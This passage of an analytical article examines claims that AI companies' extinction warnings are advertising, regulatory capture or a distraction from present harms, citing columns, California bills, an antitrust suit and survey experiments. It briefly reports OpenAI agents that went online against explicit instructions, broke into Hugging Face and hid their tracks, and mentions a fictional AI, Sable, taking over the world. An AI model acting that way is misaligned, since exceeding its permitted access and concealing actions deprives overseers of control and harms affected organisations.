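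Warnings without dates should still be checked against events. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when it finishes training and goes on to take over the world. If an AI solves a problem of that kind and no takeover follows, this does not refute their book, because Sable is an illustration and can do much besides mathematics. But it does show that an AI can have one of Sable's abilities without taking over the world.

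The weight of evidence from existing AI depends on whether there is a sharp break between AI that people can safely test and AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is, and compare relying on earlier tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after trying it only on Earth. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the break should be so clean. If capabilities grow more gradually, each stronger generation that stays under control is some evidence against the warning of catastrophe, and an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out without the company noticing at the time, is some evidence for it.

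## The charge that warnings are a sales pitch

Many critics answer warnings of catastrophe without discussing whether the catastrophe could happen. They point out that the people who warn often work for companies that sell AI, and conclude that the warnings are advertising. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who says that AI could wipe out humanity is also saying that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.
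2. A reputation for power attracts customers and investors, and makes governments more willing to write the rules a company wants.
3. AI companies therefore gain when they warn about their own products.
4. So their warnings are advertising.

The last step could mean that a sincere warning also works as advertising, that a company issues the warning in order to advertise, or that the danger is made up. Proof that fear brings in money would establish only the first and mildest of these claims. Smoke alarm manufacturers, for example, profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger.

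### From criti-hype to the columns of 2026

Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay about critics rather than companies. He complained that academics and journalists believed what start-ups said about their inventions, but called the inventions terrible instead of wonderful. He returned to the subject in a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes. He wrote that researchers who publicly decry technology's harms often go on to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

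Other writers directed the charge at people with something to sell. On its page for a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, Vice joked that people tell you technologies will ruin us all "when they're selling something". New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, written soon after the 2023 pause letter, was about Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It suggested that warning about AI kept both men in the press and made them look like gurus, but conceded that they might believe what they said.

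Several more such columns appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British writer Richard Seymour asked why Anthropic would let Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, say publicly that AI might well kill everyone. He answered that the risk justifies the company, on the reasoning that if careful people do not build the technology, less careful people will.

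Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game on X. It is hard to hold both views. A publicity department can make use of sincere believers, but calling AI risk a game implies that the people warning about it know they are playing one.

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, defends the mildest version of the charge. He thinks the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks may be real. He argues that AI costs so much to develop that investors need to believe it is the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. He jokes that such a machine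 could surely handle a few work emails. The argument is weak here, because something can be dangerous without being useful, as a deadly virus is.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball says that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by cultivating, over time, a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists assume that the builders know best and seldom ask where their claims come from. Ball thinks the real dispute is about this framing rather than about probabilities. He gives the probabilities too little weight, because if Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent were even roughly right, it would matter far more than who had framed the discussion.

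Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, is angrier with the press. In his view, talk of doom exaggerates what the software can do, prepares the way for protectionist laws, distances executives from their bad decisions, and distracts the public, a claim with a longer history. He objects that Coxon offered no evidence and that reporters did not demand any, but his remarks about Coxon's four months at Anthropic and praise for Donald Trump are merely dismissive. He also says Coxon believes that software has become sentient, though the posts that Ball and Phillips quote are about what a future superintelligence could do.

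Critics of the industry do not all agree with the charge. Ioan Marc Jones, who writes for a British campaign called Pull the Plug, accuses technology executives of criti-hype, but his *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) also calls the existential threat "very real", meaning bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. In the same week as Seymour's column, *Jacobin* published Phillips's argument that suspicion of a sales pitch should not replace examining the evidence. In another left-wing magazine, *The Nation*, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* criticizes the whole habit of calling things hype because it confuses the technical question of what AI can do with the political question of what people do with it, and a machine that works exactly as advertised can still do harm.

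### What the charge predicts

If companies invented the danger, or talk about it mainly in order to sell, several things should be true:

- The fear should be no older than the companies.
- People with nothing to sell should mostly not share it.
- Executives should sound less worried in private than in public.
- Warnings should bring in customers or investment.
- When a company withholds a model because it is dangerous, outsiders should be unable to confirm the danger.

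The fear is much older than the companies. Turing, Wiener and Good expressed it decades before chatbots were sold. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and in February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December and did not sell access to its models until 2020. Seymour himself notes that such fears were part of the reason OpenAI was founded as a competitor to DeepMind. Ball, who says the industry imposed the story, mentions Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

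Fear of AI helped to create some of the companies, which is strong evidence that marketing departments did not make it up. It is weaker evidence about how the companies use that fear now, because a sincere belief can later become profitable. Agreement within a company is also weak evidence that the fear is justified, because a firm founded out of fear of AI will tend to hire people who share it.

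Many people outside the companies share the fear. Ball reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for Google, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC in September 2026. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some of these researchers work for AI companies, and the rest may like to think their field is important. But a university professor who studies computer vision does not profit from public fear of chatbots.

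Phillips adds Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency. These examples support Coxon's claim less well, because Bailey warned about damage to the banking system and the institute studies threats such as cyberattacks. Someone can take both seriously without expecting human extinction. Disinterested commentators also include sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

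### What the founders wrote in private

Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents in which their own scientists acknowledged dangers that the companies publicly denied. If warnings about AI are a sales pitch, AI companies' internal records should show the opposite, with the companies privately unworried about dangers they warn of in public. The best material for checking this is the emails and other records from OpenAI's early years, which both sides published in the dispute over Musk's lawsuit against the company he had helped to found.

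Three of OpenAI's founders expressed concern about who would develop or control AI in messages to Musk, not to customers. In May 2015 Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and concluded that someone other than Google should develop it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence, and that they feared he might end up with that kind of control.

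Other records are less flattering. Sutskever wrote in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. In his private notes from 2017, Brockman wondered how he could make a billion dollars. The founders seem to have been both worried and ambitious, as one would expect from Serazio's mild version of the charge. This evidence is limited because each side picked documents that would help it in court, and the emails are more about who would control AI than about extinction. They also come from one company before it had a product, so we cannot infer from them what executives privately thought in 2026.

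### Whether fear brings in money

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the dangers of AI at length. Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* says this was no coincidence and calls the essay a pitch deck. But newspapers had reported in early January, before the essay appeared, that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of about $350 billion, so the essay may have helped the round but cannot have started it.

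The essay's text also does not settle whether the warnings are a sales pitch. Amodei tells readers to avoid "doomerism" and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, but a salesman and an honest person who thought the odds were fairly good would both write this.

Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of extinction, so investors do not need to hear about doom before they put money into AI. Warnings do not seem to deter them either, since in November 2026 Anthropic, which has issued such warnings, held what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

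Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI products. He found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, and the commercials he mentions are about organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If danger sold chatbots, some commercials would probably mention it. This is evidence mainly against the claim that warnings attract customers, because investors don't base their decisions on commercials.

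Fear has also made the companies unpopular with policymakers. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials and lawmakers see the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". The warnings could still have been a sales pitch that failed. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) makes a different point in the executives' favor, that most businesses have always fought limits on competition while AI companies beg for them.

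The charge is most plausible where a company sells both the danger and protection from it. *The New Republic* notes that "we are the responsible ones" is both a moral claim and a commercial advantage. Customers who believe AI is dangerous have a reason to prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. This applies more to Anthropic than to its competitors. It also applies more to warnings about misuse than to warnings about extinction, because a careful supplier can reduce the risk of misuse for its own customers but can't protect only them from extinction.

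### Regulatory capture as a separate claim

Even if fear does not sell chatbots, it might lead to rules that keep competitors out. If a law required every developer of an advanced model to spend $20 million on audits, a company with revenue of $20 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close. The large company might therefore support the law even though it would also have to pay. Regulatory capture of this kind is a real danger whether or not AI could kill anyone.

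In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they wanted burdensome licensing rules that would hurt open-source competitors, who publish their models for anyone to use. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for the same purpose. Hinton replied that he had left Google to talk about the threat, which hardly fits a conspiracy of large companies. LeCun's employer also had a stake, because Meta published its models and restrictions on open release would have harmed it more than OpenAI.

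David Sacks became the best-known advocate of this view. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that hurt start-ups. Clark called the accusation perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks is a venture capitalist, and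 start-up investors also gain or lose from such laws.

Sacks repeated the charge in 2026. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation he described the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. In December he called Amodei's newest plan "regulatory capture". According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan included compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, and government power to block training or releases.

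In May, *The New Republic* argued that Amodei's remedies were too modest for somebody who believed his warnings. By December they were much stronger, and Sacks saw self-interest in them. Many readers will be tempted to agree with both critics. Those who do will take weak proposals as proof that the company is insincere and strong ones as proof that it wants a monopoly, which leaves it no way to show good faith.

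Trump asked instead why the companies would want rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government enforced them strongly. That is close to the opposite of Sacks's charge, because the same rule cannot both enrich a company and ruin it. Deciding between the two views requires looking at particular rules.

### What the companies lobbied for

California debated two such rules. Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

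Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who speak up about dangers. Its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European arrangements.

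This record fits the capture theory badly. Most of the companies that had signed warnings about extinction opposed the stricter bill, and both bills spared small firms the main burdens. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, which is the sort of rule Ng feared. Two years later he told senators that making companies get approval before a release would be disastrous. His retreat suggests that his company found regulation less attractive as it got closer, more than it suggests a scheme to shut out competitors.

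Ng and LeCun had a better objection to SB 1047, which did not depend on anyone's motives. Start-ups often build on large models that other companies publish. If those companies could be sued over what strangers did with their models, they might stop publishing them, which would hurt the start-ups even though the law exempted them. Anthropic does not publish its models, so it would have lost little.

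Campaign spending is also evidence against the charge. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025, had commitments of more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, who was then OpenAI's president, and others. It wants light national rules instead of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Brockman was paying to defeat a supporter of safety rules while his company warned about AI's dangers, whereas a plan for regulatory capture would require funding candidates who support regulation.

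In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor safeguards. A company might do this because it feared its own technology or because it expected to cope with regulation better than its competitors. Anthropic also supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would slow down Chinese rivals. Its spending is ambiguous evidence of its motive, but the rest of the industry's spending mostly counts against the theory.

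Another difficulty with the theory is that the warnings have not achieved much. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says they are running into "political intransigence" in Washington, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Even so, the suspicion is a good reason to read a bill carefully. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised it in a single sentence, after quoting the column by VandeHei and Allen, and gave no example of a rule that would block a competitor. Noah (2026) offers a more useful response in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

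### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 14, 2026, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this question as calling the companies' bluff. Part of the answer is that companies can be sued for agreeing to slow down together. Four days after Sacks asked, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, over such an agreement.

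*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes an antitrust suit whose plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers to the companies' AI services in the United States. Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give paying customers less for their money, which would violate antitrust law.

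The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among the companies. They do not object if each company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. To win, they will have to show that the companies made such an agreement, and four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything. Altman had also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before it began safety work.

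The case fits poorly with several parts of the sales-pitch charge. Bode says nobody is actually slowing down. If he is right, the subscribers have lost nothing. If the companies did slow down, the warnings led to a worse product, at least for a while, which advertising would not normally do. A cartel could still profit, because companies that agree not to race can spend less on research and computing. Senator Josh Hawley was worried about this kind of collusion and said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption.

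The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, distrusts the companies because he takes the warnings about AI seriously. He said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

### Restricted releases

A company can attract publicity by saying that a model is too dangerous to release. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full version of GPT-2, a model that could continue any piece of text, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Amodei and Clark both worked there at the time.

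OpenAI had not shown that GPT-2 would do such damage. It was making a forecast, and called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Over the following months it released larger versions. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had already built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 is the best example for those who regard restricted releases as publicity. But OpenAI stated its reasons, checked them and lifted the restriction within nine months, and a pure publicity stunt would not have required it to check them.

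Anthropic had better evidence in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws that human experts had missed, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Outsiders could check such a claim by looking for the flaw in the code, and the programmers who maintain the code had to repair it. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three out of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

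The danger was therefore real enough to demonstrate, and the announcement was also very good publicity, especially with customers who buy security software. A company short of computing power may also have commercial reasons to start with a few large customers. Outsiders could verify more about one release than the other, and that difference is a better guide than the amount of press coverage. Neither release provides direct evidence about extinction, since spam and hacking are much smaller dangers.

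### How much a motive should count

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and then hears a warning about it. How far the warning should move that estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give it in either case. Bayes' rule puts this as

P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) / P(warning),

where P(warning) is the overall chance of hearing the warning, whether or not the danger is real.

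The danger is real in 10 of a hundred imaginary cases. An executive who gains from fear warns in 90 percent of the real cases and 60 percent of the others, which makes 9 true warnings and 54 false ones. A reader who hears the executive's warning should therefore put the chance that the danger is real at 9 in 63, or about 14 percent. Someone with nothing to gain also warns in 90 percent of the real cases but in only 20 percent of the others, which makes 9 true warnings and 18 false ones. That raises the chance to 9 in 27, or about 33 percent.

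| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always talks up the danger | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Gains from fear | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Gains nothing | 90% | 20% | 33% |

All these figures are invented, but the first row's result does not depend on them. If a warning is pure advertising, which the company would have issued whether or not there was a danger, the reader learns nothing from it and should stay at 10 percent. The estimate would fall only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. So the sales-pitch charge can at most justify disregarding a warning, and gives nobody a reason to think the danger smaller than they did before the executive spoke.

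Reassurance from people who profit when the public is calm deserves the same treatment. Suppose a chip seller would call the danger nonsense 90 percent of the time if it were not real and 80 percent of the time if it were. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the danger was real should lower that estimate only to 9 percent after hearing him say so.

The main disagreement is over the 60 percent figure. The founders' emails and the long history of the fear are reasons to lower it, and the commercial value of a reputation for caution is a reason to raise it. It would also be a mistake to apply the rule again for every employee who repeats the warning, because ten colleagues who read the same papers and own shares in the same company provide evidence closer to that of one independent witness than ten.

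All this applies to testimony, where readers have to take somebody's word. If readers can examine an argument, the motives of the person making it do not make it better or worse. The flaw in OpenBSD, for example, existed regardless of what Anthropic hoped to earn by announcing it.

Seymour makes an argument of this kind in his column. He holds that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. When researchers say that a model "wants" something, they are describing a regular pattern in its output, and he thinks people who give the warnings treat this pattern as an inner force that could produce new goals, such as a wish to stay switched on. This is a legitimate objection that would need an answer, but Huang did not make it.

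The usual answer is that the harm depends on what a system does, not on whether it has an inner life. Phillips points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They had been explicitly told to stay off the internet, but went online anyway and tried to hide their tracks. Seymour could call this one more pattern in the output, but engineers would still have to find out how to prevent it. His objection is strongest against the further claim that such a pattern would grow into a plan to eliminate humanity, which the incident does not show.

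## The charge that warnings distract from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction take attention that other problems need. In their view, while newspapers, donors and lawmakers worry about a superintelligence that nobody has built, companies keep selling software that unfairly rejects job applicants or makes fake pornography of real people. This objection is about how warnings affect other people's priorities, so it doesn't depend on whether the people giving them are sincere.

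### Who makes the charge

The worry is older than ChatGPT. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that Tegmark and Bostrom's wonderful stories about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

The 2023 pause letter turned this worry into a public dispute. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors replied on March 31. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) listed three harms that they thought the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks, but objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that people who think of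 a chatbot as a mind will blame it for what it does when they should blame the company that built it.

Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted to give a say to people AI already affects, such as gig workers, artists, and workers traumatized by filtering chatbots' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The four were too harsh in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because it asked about propaganda and lost jobs and called for liability.

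Bender and Gebru still hold this position. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies are "saying 'look over here'" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complained that executives market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". AI's recent progress does not refute this complaint, since a model that can finish a day's programming may still be bad at deciding who should get a loan.

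*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) repeated the charge in The Intercept after Altman, Amodei and Musk called for slower development. Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe, but writes that talk of existential risk is in any case a "highly convenient way to not address" harms that people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few days earlier is a simpler explanation for the timing. The opposition she describes had also grown during three years of prominent warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings make the public forget present harms.

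In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that people who assume superintelligence is coming stop asking what kinds of AI they want and ask only how to align the kind they expect to get. They add that extinction is a comfortable subject for a company, because its profits are safe if its AI stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. A rule against biased hiring software, by contrast, could cost the company money next year.

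Some people who make a similar complaint take a wide range of AI risks seriously. Gary Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse, although many other risks are real.

### Four things that warnings might divert

Someone who calls warnings a distraction may have any of four things in mind:

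- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost work.
- **Space in the news:** editors run stories about superintelligence instead of stories about people whom AI has harmed.
- **Research money:** foundations and governments pay for work on controlling future systems and have less left for studying present ones.
- **Lawmakers' time:** legislatures hold hearings and write bills about catastrophe, and rules for ordinary uses of AI have to wait.

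Funding, public opinion and regulation can change independently. A foundation might move all its grants to alignment research without affecting public opinion, and the public might become terrified of extinction while lawmakers continued to regulate deepfakes.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the charge in interviews and opinion pieces, where they seldom spell out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to set out the full argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of the group are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The people they cite for the argument include Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, so it can suit an AI company too.

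Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that such talk is a distraction. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

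| Claimed effect | Is it happening? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown. The money could help with both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners also take part | More likely their existing power and wealth | It could, but companies in many industries resist regulation |
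| Companies steer discussion toward future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | To some extent, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians write laws mainly about future AI | Evidence points the other way | No. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger of a technology can extend to its other dangers. They allow for "some" distraction. For instance, one camp might prioritize removing bias from training data while the other considers that work useless. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

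They are persuasive about causes, especially on investment, but some of their examples are weak. To show that companies care about present harms, they note that Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. This shows that a scandal can hurt a brand, but it doesn't show what executives emphasize when they meet lawmakers. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a mixed example because California's legislature had already spent time debating and passing the bill. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also addresses severe risks from the largest models.

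The reconstruction also requires critics to show all four effects, though one large effect would be enough to cause a distraction. It leaves out the simplest argument, which is that front pages and grant budgets have limited space. Critics could make that argument without any claims about hype or executives.

### What happens to readers' concern

Only the claim about public concern has had a direct experimental test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could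 not choose them to fit the results.

Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

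Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. This question mixes up an outcome's probability with its seriousness, so participants in the second experiment separately rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Participants in the third experiment answered all three questions.

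The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed them.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
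|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Testing that many will produce some small p-values by luck, so they adjusted theirs upward. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is clearly more than chance.

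In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This was the one decrease, and it is what the distraction claim predicts, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it and deserves more weight, because it was larger and each participant rated every statement in a category instead of one. However, it included only Americans, so it cannot rule out a drop among the British participants.

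The question about impact may also be a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, but few can have meant that a catastrophe for humanity is no more significant than biased decisions or lost jobs.

People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential warnings do not distract from immediate harms, though in their results section they report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

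The experiments tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, and three years of headlines might affect people differently. Because the comparison group read nothing, some of the increase in concern may come from reading any alarming news about AI. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, while an editor with one front page or a donor with one budget has to choose. The first two experiments did ask people to rank risks, but the main article focuses on the ratings.

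*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, rightly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but considers the effects on institutions, funding and regulators an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

### News and money

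Studies of AI news offer little sign that coverage of extinction has crowded out coverage of other dangers. In the American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, social, economic and environmental harms appeared nearly twice as often as failures of AI systems, including loss of control. Ryazanov and colleagues measured a rise in talk of danger, and much of that rise was about specific abuses. But both samples end well before the warnings of September 2026.

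Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on wider attention and funding from a 2023 analysis by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, so their verdict is not independent of that analysis. It found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after extinction became a major topic that spring, and that prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. A statistical model used to isolate the effect of interest in extinction showed mostly small or uncertain effects. The clearest exception was copyright, which tended to attract less interest when interest in extinction was higher. The model assumes that no hidden factor influenced both, which is unlikely when so much else was happening in AI.

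Grants to critics of present harms also grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, a grant worth about $114,000 a year in 2021 and a new one worth about $443,000 a year in August 2023. Its grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

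These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support, but warnings could distract from present harms without causing one. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI one year, 40 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 80 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms would have doubled while its share fell from 40 percent to 27 percent. ChatGPT increased attention to AI as a whole, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction, but nobody has measured that difference.

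AlgorithmWatch's paper gives the charge some support. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They add that work on immediate risks, such as chatbots that manipulate users' emotions, can suffer when much of the funding for alignment goes to existential risk. The total shows that safety research was well funded, but not that the money was diverted from critics of present harms, since a donor who cares most about human survival might otherwise have funded work on pandemics.

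### Lawmakers' time

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that the warnings changed what politicians meant by AI risk. Kayser-Bril notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 listed proven risks and did not mention the collapse of society. In a September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed, and she has since pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

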